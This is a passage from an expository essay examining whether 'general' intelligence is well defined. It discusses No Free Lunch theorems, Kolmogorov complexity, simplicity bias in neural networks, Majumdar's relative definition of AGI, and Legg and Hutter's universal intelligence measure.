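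Much of this disagreement is about resources. Richards was thinking of a single trained network that does each task itself, whereas Byrnes allows the system to build or borrow tools, including other AIs. Both can be right, since a system could fail without tools and time but succeed with them. The von Neumann example is only a thought experiment, so it shows that Richards's conclusion does not follow, but it does not establish how far one set of skills extends.

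Hoel tries to supply the missing premises from biology. He asks readers to imagine a "superorganism" fitter than every existing organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. One can define such a creature, but evolution could never produce it, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligence. A generalist that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that gave up some abilities to improve others.

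This analogy again requires a general intelligence to be best everywhere. Humans are worse than orcas at hunting in the sea, yet they live on every continent. One reader commented on the essay that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, even if trade-offs become unavoidable at some point. Evolved brains may be a long way from that point. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Hoel, argues that the trade-offs that constrain human thinking need not constrain machines.

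Hoel also cited a study of game-playing programs in which no program did well across all the games. In a later note, he acknowledged that individual systems had since become very good at multiple tasks, and said he expected human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He still considers true superintelligence impossible. So even by his own account, his principle is no longer an objection to AGI in the usual sense.

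### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarize the results that do not need equal weights in one statement: "there is no universal data-only learning algorithm". A data-only algorithm takes only data as input. They argue that many standard methods also take a second input, which they call a model and which may be a list of candidate rules or a set of prior probabilities. The model contains the inductive bias, and the user supplies a new model for each application.

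Suppose a procedure picks whichever candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the data, and in the three-feature case the correct label is yes exactly when the *third* feature is present. If the procedure's list contains only the four special labellings, which depend on the first feature or on none, the two candidates with the fewest mistakes both answer no for all three unseen objects, and one of the three answers is right. If the list instead contains always yes, always no, yes when the third feature is present, and yes when it is absent, the procedure picks the correct rule and gets all three right.

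The data and the procedure are the same in both cases. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, it makes little sense to ask which facts about the world would justify the procedure by itself, but learning theory provides guarantees about how well it does relative to the list it receives. They borrow this idea from philosophers who find a mistake in Hume's argument about induction. Every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but this does not imply that all such inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature.

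This gives "general" a meaning consistent with the theorems, because one procedure can work with many different models even though no single model suits every problem. It is less helpful for a machine that has to work alone, because the machine must choose its own models. A procedure combined with a fixed way of choosing models is again a learner whose only input is data, so it will do badly in some situations where another learner does well.

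Experience alone cannot remove this limit. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem also applies to learning which problems to expect. If every possible sequence of problems is given equal weight, even the full solutions to many earlier problems give a learner no information about the next one. Any method that predicts better than chance must therefore start with some bias that did not come from its data.

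They favour a bias towards rules that a short computer program can express, given all the information already available. They prove that an ideal predictor with this bias can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival has extra information about the data built in. No computer can run the ideal predictor exactly, so it does not contradict Putnam's proof that every machine predictor gets some rule-governed sequence wrong. But their result does show that a biased learner can compete with specialists across a very wide range of problems.

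Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their reply leaves the choice of model unjustified. Any justification would rest on earlier assumptions that also need justifying, which eventually leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Human scientists face the same problem, so it is hardly specific to AGI.

### Finite energy and endless tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the No Free Lunch argument in terms of energy. They argue that an agent that uses finite energy to learn a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because the energy available for each task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. For example, if an agent divides energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n.

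The energy argument is separate from the theorem, though they present it as another way of framing the theorem. The theorems do not involve energy and hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power and only eight possible labellings to consider. The energy argument does not require equal weights or random labels, so it would also apply to an endless list of perfectly orderly tasks if each needed its own share of the energy.

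That last condition means that the tasks share nothing. This matters because when tasks do have something in common, one method can solve infinitely many of them. A child, for example, learns one method for adding any two whole numbers, and longer sums take more time but no more learning.

Most cases lie between addition and tasks with nothing in common. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of energy for learning and the first task takes 100. Each later task takes less, depending on how much it has in common with the earlier ones.

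| Saving on each later task | Cost of each later task | Tasks the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 11 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 19 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 91 |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 901 |
| 100 per cent | 0 | No limit |

When tasks share only a little, the argument is almost as strong, because a saving of 10 per cent lets the agent learn just one more task. If each task needs a fixed amount of energy, however small, the agent also cannot learn an infinite set. But the argument doesn't show whether the limit is ten tasks or ten million. Goldfeder and colleagues call one definition infeasible even though it requires only human-level performance on a "wide range" of tasks. A wide range can be finite, so the reason cannot be that each task's share of energy shrinks towards zero.

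Even an infinite set of unrelated tasks does not guarantee a low overall score. If the tasks can be listed and their weights add up to 1, some finite group carries at least 99 per cent of the weight. An agent that mastered this group would score well without learning anything else. The group might be far too large for any real agent, but showing this would require an estimate of its size and the resources needed to master it. Goldfeder and colleagues make no such estimate when they use the energy argument against Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers all computable environments but gives more weight to simpler ones.

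They do have evidence that training one network on several tasks can produce "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity and performance suffers. If each later task in the example needed 110 units instead of 100, the agent could learn only nine. But they accept that tasks with a common structure can help each other. They also note that some large models send each query to a specialized part of the network, which they see as an admission that specialization is necessary. This may be good engineering, but a definition based on what a system can do gives no reason to exclude a system with specialized parts.

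Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If resources are fixed and the tasks share no structure, a system that learns both will have less to devote to each than a specialist would. A system with twice the resources could match both specialists, and it might need much less than that on tasks where the specialist has stopped improving. The argument is therefore a reason to consider specialists when resources are scarce, but deriving a limit on breadth from it also requires knowing what resources the tasks need together. Majumdar reaches the related result that, with finite resources, the structure that families of tasks share limits how far learning can transfer between them.

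## Whether real problems share enough structure for one general learner

The No Free Lunch theorems give every possible labelling equal weight, and nearly all possible labellings look like the results of coin tosses. If the problems people face are more orderly than that, a single learner might do well on many of them. Kolmogorov complexity gives a precise way to measure how orderly a labelling is.

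### Why most strings have no shorter description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because one line of code can print it. A string that records a million coin tosses usually has high complexity, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. A labelling can also be written as a string, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

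A program is itself a string of bits, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs with n − k bits or fewer. Each outputs at most one string, but there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The proportion of these strings that some program shortens by at least k bits is therefore less than

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

Fewer than one string in 512 can be compressed by at least 10 bits, and fewer than one in 524,288 by at least 20 bits. These limits don't depend on the length n, so they apply even to strings a million bits long, where 20 bits is a tiny saving.

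One short program that outputs a string is enough to show that the string has low complexity. But nobody can verify that a particular long string has high complexity, since there might be a short program that nobody has found.

### Random labels and real ones

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets have low complexity and that neural networks have a bias toward low complexity. They begin with their own No Free Lunch theorem. A classifier that gives each possible label a probability can also compress labels, because a label with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. That is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits if p is 0.9. These bits and a description of the classifier are enough to reconstruct all the labels, so if the labels are incompressible, the bits and description together cannot be much shorter than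 a plain list of the labels.

For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

average bits per label ≥ log₂ C − (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n,

where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant that depends on the language. With a million yes/no labels, guessing costs 1 bit per label, and a classifier with a 10,000-bit description cannot get below about 0.99.

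This theorem, unlike the original ones, covers the data the classifier trained on. A classifier can fit random labels only if its description is long enough to memorise them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which large image networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, then did badly on new images.

Real labels turned out to be very different from random ones. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data from various fields and on two standard collections of small images. They added up the bits needed for the compressed network, the decoding program and the labels. For both image collections and most of the tables, the total was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. If the labels were random, the chance of saving even 100 bits would be less than one in 10²⁹.

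The textbook version of the No Free Lunch theorem also treats all inputs as equally likely, but *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that a learner may need far fewer examples if some inputs are much more common than others. The number needed depends roughly on the exponential of the Rényi entropy, which is an effective count of inputs. If only 1,000 of a million possible inputs ever occur, all equally often, the effective count is 1,000. The paper also gives a No Free Lunch theorem for uneven distributions, so there is a limit to this reduction.

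### One bias in several domains

Few people thought that real labels were random, so the more important question for general intelligence is whether one learner can exploit the structure of very different datasets. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed to detect local patterns anywhere in a picture. They gave the networks tables from areas such as click prediction and airline delays, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per column. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no spatial relationship.

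Their explanation is that the trained networks were highly compressible. If a network compresses to K bits and has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a network compressed to 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 6 percentage points. The network's size before compression does not affect this term. On the tables, the limits calculated this way were close to the measured errors. This is good evidence that a bias designed for pictures can help elsewhere, but it does not show that this bias is the best one for tables.

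The same paper tested language models, now several generations old, on number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of the model assigned higher probability to simple sequences than smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, but GPT-2 showed a similar bias before any training, when its internal settings were random. It was exponentially more likely to produce ten-symbol sequences that repeated a short pattern than ones with no short pattern, and training strengthened this tendency. The untrained model's bias must come from its design, although repetition is only one kind of simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews similar results for networks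 with yes/no inputs, like those in the three-feature case. Simple networks with random settings produce lopsided labellings, such as nearly all yes, far more often than they would if every labelling were equally likely.

People often choose a different learner for each problem, but Goldblum and colleagues argue that a machine could make this choice too. Suppose it tests 100 million candidates on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best. With more than 99 per cent probability, the winner's measured error is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A collection of specialised learners can therefore become one general learner, provided that it includes a good candidate for each problem, which the calculation does not guarantee.

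### Problems that need a different bias

Later work has found real tasks on which the usual bias towards simple functions is a handicap. Earlier research had traced much of this bias to ReLU, the most common activation function, which is the curve that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for a new curve for each dataset, choosing whichever gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

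On four standard image collections, the new curves were barely better than ReLU. But on 16 tables of data, ordinary networks often did worse than decision trees, an older method that applies a series of tests to the data. The new curves closed this gap. In a table, a small change, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a network biased towards smooth functions has difficulty representing this. The best level of complexity also varied from table to table.

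These results are compatible with the convolutional network's success on tables, because a learner with a poorly matched bias can do much better than guessing and still do worse than one with a well-matched bias. The search procedure was a single method that found a suitable bias for each dataset, which is what a general learner would have to do. But it was also biased, because it considered only networks of a certain kind.

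### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Its defenders cite the invariance theorem, by which the complexities of a string in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the constant becomes negligible as strings get longer if the languages are fixed first, but if the string is fixed first, two languages can differ by any amount in how complex they make it. For example, a list of a million coin tosses would be simple in a language that had a command for printing that particular list.

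This makes it harder to say that learners succeed because they favour *simple* rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that classical learning theory gives guarantees for small classes of rules, whether or not the individual rules are simple. The evidence that real labels are not random still holds, because the counting argument works for any language chosen before seeing the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example using the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. One class contains the 361 rules of the form ax + b, and another the 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has a rule that fits the data perfectly, but the first rule predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. Because the classes are the same size, learning theory gives both the same protection against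 overfitting and does not explain why nearly everyone would choose the first rule.

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual rule to success on new data the way learning theory does for classes of rules. They think that calling a network's bias "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The compression formula above still depends on that assumption, because it gives a useful limit only if rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which depends on the problem.

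### Unequal weights do not choose a learner

Wolpert accepts that some methods do better than others in practice, but he questions what justifies using them. Arguments that real problems have unequal weights, he writes, "do not, by themselves, establish anything whatsoever" about which search algorithm to use. The weights might favour the contrarian, for example if the four special labellings never occurred and the rest were equally common.

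Goldblum and colleagues argue that the common problems are the compressible ones, which is a stronger claim than that the weights are unequal. Wolpert had already answered earlier work that used Kolmogorov complexity in this way. He says such work assumes a *prior* (a set of weights chosen before seeing any data) that favours short programs, then shows that some learners do better than others under that prior. This result is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorems.

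One could reply that Goldblum and colleagues tested real datasets rather than just assuming their weights. An example from Wolpert challenges this reply. Suppose Professor Smith's search methods have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. If every possible universe counts equally, a rule that bets on whoever has lost more often does just as well as one that bets on whoever has won more often, even if Jones always searches at random.

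The same goes for datasets. If every sequence of results counts equally, a long run of compressible datasets is no evidence that the next one will be compressible. Ebtekar and colleagues, who proved the general result about learning from past problems, make this objection to Goldblum and colleagues.

### Hume's problem

The problem goes back to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone cannot justify it, because a pattern could stop without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because relying on the fact that past patterns have usually continued assumes that the future will be like the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the No Free Lunch theorems as versions of Hume's argument about logic. The objection to relying on past datasets corresponds to his argument about experience.

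Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible reasons for expecting a simplicity bias to work. The first is that the world is simple. This is a very strong claim, and someone who infers it from the success of machine learning cannot use it to explain that success. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, though this is less plausible for text taken from the internet. The third is that each domain has its own structure, as some researchers argue is true of images. This best fits the differences between images and tables, but it offers no single principle for all domains.

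Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid assumptions about the world by comparing their ideal predictor only with predictors that are *accessible*, meaning a short program can produce them from information already at hand. The text of *Hamlet* is accessible to anyone with an internet connection, but next year's sports results are not. But a computer could only approximate the ideal predictor, and Sterkenburg argues that any computable rule for when to stop approximating and make a prediction would lose the universal guarantee.

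Wolpert also applies the theorems to human science by treating a scientist as a learner and each possible universe as a function from experiments to results. A scientist who does better than a colleague in some universes must do worse in others, but few people would conclude that physics is impossible.

Wolpert is right that no amount of data can justify a learner without some assumption about which problems are likely. But engineers and scientists already make such assumptions, and a machine can rely on the same ones. If those assumptions hold, broad competence is possible, and the experiments on pictures, tables and number sequences suggest that one kind of learner can handle a wide range of problems. Its competence still depends on the structure those problems share, so even a learner that did well on all of them could fail in a world with a different structure.

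## Why "all problems" does not name a definite set

A definition of AGI that covers "all problems" has to specify what the problems are and how much each one counts. This was easy in the three-feature case, which had exactly 256 labellings and an obvious way to weight them equally, but most collections of problems have no definite size and no obvious equal weighting.

### More functions than anyone could write down

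A yes/no function of n binary features gives an answer for each of 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. There are 256 for three features and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. A table of one ten-feature function takes 1,024 bits. By the counting argument for strings, hardly any of these functions has a description much shorter than its table.

With 300 features, enough for only a black-and-white picture of 20 by 15 pixels, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nearly all functions of 300 features are therefore problems that nobody could state or set as a test.

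*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* uses the size of this space to argue that people are not general, because their finite memory, time and attention let them represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions. The same is true of any machine. A terabyte of memory holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so its contents can represent at most 2^(8 × 10¹²) different functions, but there are about 2^(10¹⁵) functions of 50 features. Each extra feature doubles the memory needed to cover them all.

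No physical system could represent most functions. But the set of functions is definite once someone fixes the number of features, and a tiny share of them might include everything anyone cares about. The size of that share matters only if each function counts as one problem and all problems count equally.

### Where one problem ends and the next begins

Splitting "translating a letter" into three languages raised the office program's average from 75 to 80, although the program had not changed. Large benchmarks have the same weakness. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that an agent can beat the leading methods on average by specialising in one group of tasks, without improving on the rest. Suppose 40 of 100 games are mazes, and an agent that scored 50 on every game improves to 90 on the mazes. Its average rises to 66. If the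 40 mazes counted as a single game, it would rise to only 50.7.

The scale of the scores matters too. If one game gives up to 10 points and another up to 10,000, the average depends almost entirely on the second. Hernández-Orallo mentions the usual remedy of rescaling each task's scores to have the same average and spread across the agents tested. But then an agent's overall score depends on which other agents took the test.

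Merging similar problems to avoid double counting requires a measure of similarity, and the *ugly duckling theorem* of 1969 shows that simply counting shared properties does not provide one. For example, the three tasks of translating a French letter, translating a German letter and mending a tap form 2³ = 8 possible groups, including the empty one. Each group can be treated as a property that a task either has or lacks.

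| Pair of tasks | Groupings that contain both or neither |
|---|---|
| French letter, German letter | 4 of 8 |
| French letter, tap | 4 of 8 |
| German letter, tap | 4 of 8 |

By this count, the French letter is as similar to the tap as to the German letter. The proof works for any number of tasks. We can pair up the groupings so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they include the French letter. For any other task, exactly one grouping in each pair either includes both that task and the French letter or excludes both. Exactly half of all groupings therefore treat those two tasks alike, and the same argument applies to any other two tasks.

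People judge the two letters to be more alike because they give some properties, such as "involves translation", more weight than others, such as "is either the French letter or the tap". This is sensible, but the weights have to come from something other than the count. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986), by the theorem's discoverer, groups the theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. Goodman called an emerald "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. "Green" seems more basic, but in a language that started from "grue" and its opposite, a definition of "green" would need to mention the date.

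Physicists have had the same difficulty counting cases. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states, and all cases are equally likely. How likely are the particles to share a state?

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Chance of sharing a state |
|---|---|---|
| Which particle is in which state (Maxwell–Boltzmann) | 4 | 1/2 |
| How many particles are in each state (Bose–Einstein) | 3 | 2/3 |
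| The same, with at most one particle per state (Fermi–Dirac) | 1 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that photons follow the Bose–Einstein count, electrons follow the Fermi–Dirac count, and no known particles follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann count. It took experiments to discover this. One could also experiment on tasks, by checking whether learning to translate French letters helps with German ones. But the result would depend on the learner, since a person who reads only French and a program trained on both languages would produce different results.

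### Equal weights on an endless list

Even if the set of problems is settled, weighting them equally may be impossible. For example, one can number all possible computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, but no weighting gives each of them an equal share of a total of 1. If each program has a weight of one in a billion, the first two billion already add up to 2. If each has a weight of zero, the total is zero.

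If we weight the first N problems equally and let N grow, the value that the average score approaches can depend on the order of the list. Suppose an agent solves exactly the even-numbered problems. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, ... its average approaches 1/2. The order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ... also includes every problem exactly once, but it puts two odd numbers before each even one, so the average approaches 1/3.

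Hernández-Orallo describes two ways of making "all possible tasks" precise that lead to opposite conclusions. If every output of a problem is equally likely, the No Free Lunch theorems apply and no agent is better than any other. If the problems are programs, they cannot all have equal weight, but a weighting that favours short programs allows some agents to be better in general. A third approach, which also allows some agents to be better than others, gives equal weight to the possible *solutions* at each level of difficulty and then combines the levels.

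Problems that vary continuously cause a different difficulty, because they can be weighted equally in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Suppose a robot can pick up only those with sides of up to half a foot. If all side lengths count equally, it succeeds on half of the cubes. But a cube with half-foot sides has a face area of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot. The same robot therefore succeeds on a quarter of the same range of cubes if all face areas count equally, and on an eighth if all volumes do.

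The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to remove this ambiguity by requiring the same answer to equivalent versions of a problem. For the cubes, one could give equal weight to every doubling in size. If the sides range from an eighth of a foot to one foot, there are three doublings and the robot can handle two, so it succeeds on two-thirds of the weight. Measuring the cubes by area or volume gives the same answer. But someone still has to choose the range, because the answer becomes three-quarters if the smallest cube has a side of a sixteenth of a foot, and with no smallest cube there are infinitely many doublings to share the weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaynes's method works well when it leaves exactly one possible weighting, but it does not always do so.

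Equal weighting is still useful when there is an obvious way to describe the possibilities, as when a prize is behind one of three doors. Applying it to "all problems" causes trouble because there is no obvious way to describe them.

### Tasks that no program can solve

No program can do certain tasks, whatever weight those tasks are given. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

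A halting tester would also settle ordinary mathematical questions, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first exception. The tester would settle the conjecture by determining whether that program ever stops, without any mathematical insight.

No agent can solve every task perfectly if the tasks include the halting problem, but an agent's average score could still be high. For example, an agent could run each program for an hour, then answer "stops" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" otherwise. It would be wrong only about programs that stop after more than an hour, so its score would depend on how much weight those programs have in the average. An agent can also determine whether any program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

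### Majumdar's definition

Majumdar responds to these difficulties by building the choices into the definition. The claim "A is an AGI" becomes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B),

where T is a family of tasks, μ the weights on them, Π the measure of performance and B the budget of resources. To qualify, the agent must meet nine conditions. It must do well on most of the weight, adapt to new tasks within a limited number of tries, benefit from earlier tasks, combine tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes to them. It must also pursue high-level goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

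An agent must meet all nine conditions to be an AGI, and one of them is that tools raise its average score by at least some fixed amount. An agent that already had a perfect score without tools would therefore not be an AGI.

Majumdar argues that AGI cannot simply mean solving all problems. An unrestricted class of tasks includes the halting problem, so no agent can solve everything in it. If someone restricts the class to tasks that an agent can solve, the restriction "carries all the substantive content", and "universal problem solver" is only a new name for competence in a limited domain.

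The argument about unrestricted tasks is sound if solving means perfect success, but the argument about restricted tasks proves less than Majumdar suggests. The claim "She can learn any human language in a year" is restricted to human languages, yet it is remarkable and probably false of everyone. A restriction makes a claim empty only if it is chosen to fit whatever the agent can already do. Majumdar's own definition is not empty, though it is also restricted to a family of tasks.

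Another theorem concerns agents that must reach a given average score under every possible weighting of a finite list of tasks. Since one weighting puts everything on the agent's worst task, the agent must reach that score on every task. If the required score is 70, for example, an office program that scores at least 70 on all four of its tasks passes under any weighting. This standard therefore defines AGI independently of the weights, although Majumdar concludes that no such definition is possible. The standard is demanding, and Majumdar rightly objects that adding one very hard task to the list can change whether an agent meets it.

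Majumdar's theorem about small shifts is too strong as stated, because it holds only if the shift uses up the agent's margin. Under a related theorem, an agent is not robust if some change to the tasks harms its performance on any positive share of the weight. This is a plainer mistake, because the conclusion follows only if the definition of robustness allows no failures. If the definition allows failures on 5 per cent of the weight and the change does harm on 1 per cent, the agent still meets the condition.

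### Undecidable but well defined

Majumdar also argues that no program can certify which agents are AGIs. The argument uses *Rice's theorem*, a 1951 result about properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly sort all programs by whether they have it.

The proof uses a certifier to test whether a program P ever stops. It constructs an agent that first runs P and then does whatever a known AGI does. The agent is an AGI if P stops, but if P runs forever, the agent never does anything else and so is not an AGI. A certifier that always judged such agents correctly would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no program can do for every P. Majumdar infers that an AI cannot reliably certify itself or its successors as AGIs, and that self-improvement plans that depend on such certification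 are "ill-posed".

But Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program ever prints "hello", or whether a payroll program ever pays someone twice. These properties are clear, and programmers can often prove that a particular program has or lacks them. The theorem only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. A certifier that sometimes answered "don't know" could still be useful, and a self-improving AI could limit itself to successors it could check. The theorem also assumes that each program definitely has or lacks the property, so it is hardly evidence that AGI is undefined.

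Applying it here is also a problem because Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. An agent that began by running P would fail if P used up the agent's time, whether or not P would have stopped later, so an evaluator could no longer tell from the verdict whether P stops. With a finite list of tasks, the evaluator could run the agent on each one until it finished or exhausted its budget, repeating the runs if chance played a part.

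If the list is too long for this, the evaluator can draw tasks at random according to their weights. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 per cent or more would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of failing 20 or fewer of 1,000 tasks drawn this way. Sampling cannot settle cases where the true rate is very close to the limit, but it has the same limitation when used to test whether a factory's light bulbs meet a standard.

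### Relative terms that are still useful

Majumdar's central point is that AGI is relative to a choice of tasks and standards. Biological fitness is similarly relative to an environment, but biologists still treat it as a meaningful concept. For example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, which helps them only where malaria is common.

The imaginary creatures that Ebtekar and colleagues use to model evolution are a simpler example. Suppose a creature returns every number from 0 to 18 unchanged. If survival requires returning the number unchanged, the creature survives every test. If survival requires rounding down to the nearest multiple of ten, it survives only when the number is 0 or 10. Its fitness is defined only relative to a survival rule.

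The comparison with fitness is limited because an organism's surroundings determine which environment is relevant, while someone has to choose the tasks for an AGI. People often choose the tasks that humans can do. Majumdar calls forecasting AGI's arrival a category error, but a forecast avoids this objection if it specifies the tasks and the required standard.

Public claims about AGI often leave these choices out. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements by Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang said AGI had arrived and Brockman said he thought "we're there". Neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Even within one test, the score can depend heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions,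 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It would meet a pass mark of 80 per cent only in the second set-up.

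## Measuring intelligence across every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most serious attempt so far to define general intelligence without reference to human tasks. Legg also suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. The paper condenses dozens of informal definitions into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turns that idea into a formula covering every environment a computer could simulate.

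### The formula

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good learner would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

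The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e), summed over all environments e in E.

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. "Computable" means that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward, so E includes games of chance. V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment e. K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits on a chosen *reference machine*, which amounts to a choice of programming language. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(e)), so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. On the machines Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1.

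This measure settles most of the choices that other definitions leave open. It includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The agent may use unlimited computation, but rewards it misses while learning are lost, so fast learners score higher. However, the formula only ranks agents and doesn't set a score above which an agent counts as an AGI.

Legg and Hutter check the ranking on some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and one that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. A longer memory or the ability to plan a step ahead raises the score further. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below the simple table-based agent, because chess is a single complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others.

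### Why the agents do not tie

Legg and Hutter reply to Edmonds that the No Free Lunch theorems do not apply to their measure because it does not give every environment equal weight. Nor could it, since there are infinitely many environments.

An example from Legg and Hutter shows the effect of the unequal weights. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After twelve rounds you have worked this out, but if you answer yes in the thirteenth, the questioner will shoot you. Legg and Hutter argue that yes is still the intelligent answer, because you have seen no sign of the danger. Suppose the shooting adds 10 bits to the program for this game. The version without it then has about a thousand times as much weight, so an agent that keeps saying yes does well on average.

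AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, in proportion to its weight and to how well it predicted those events. It then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Suppose only two environments are left, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If pressing left gives a reward in the simpler one and pressing right gives the same reward in the other, AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the simpler environment and presses right.

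No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its inventors still use it to mark the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI". It describes human-level AGI and superintelligence, the points on the continuum that concern most people, only informally.

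### A definition that nobody can calculate

Nobody can compute Υ for any agent, because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter answer that they have offered a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of a random sequence. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. No one can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many particular ones. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random.

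This is a good reply to the charge that an incomputable definition is meaningless. But it assumes that approximations get closer to a single quantity, which is true only after someone has chosen the reference machine. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the incomputable sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the score easy to calculate, but someone still has to choose the tasks and weights.

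The measure also ignores how much computation the agent uses, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out. An impossibly large table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it earned enough reward. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Anyone who, like Wang, thinks intelligence means doing well with limited resources will want a different formula.

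### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

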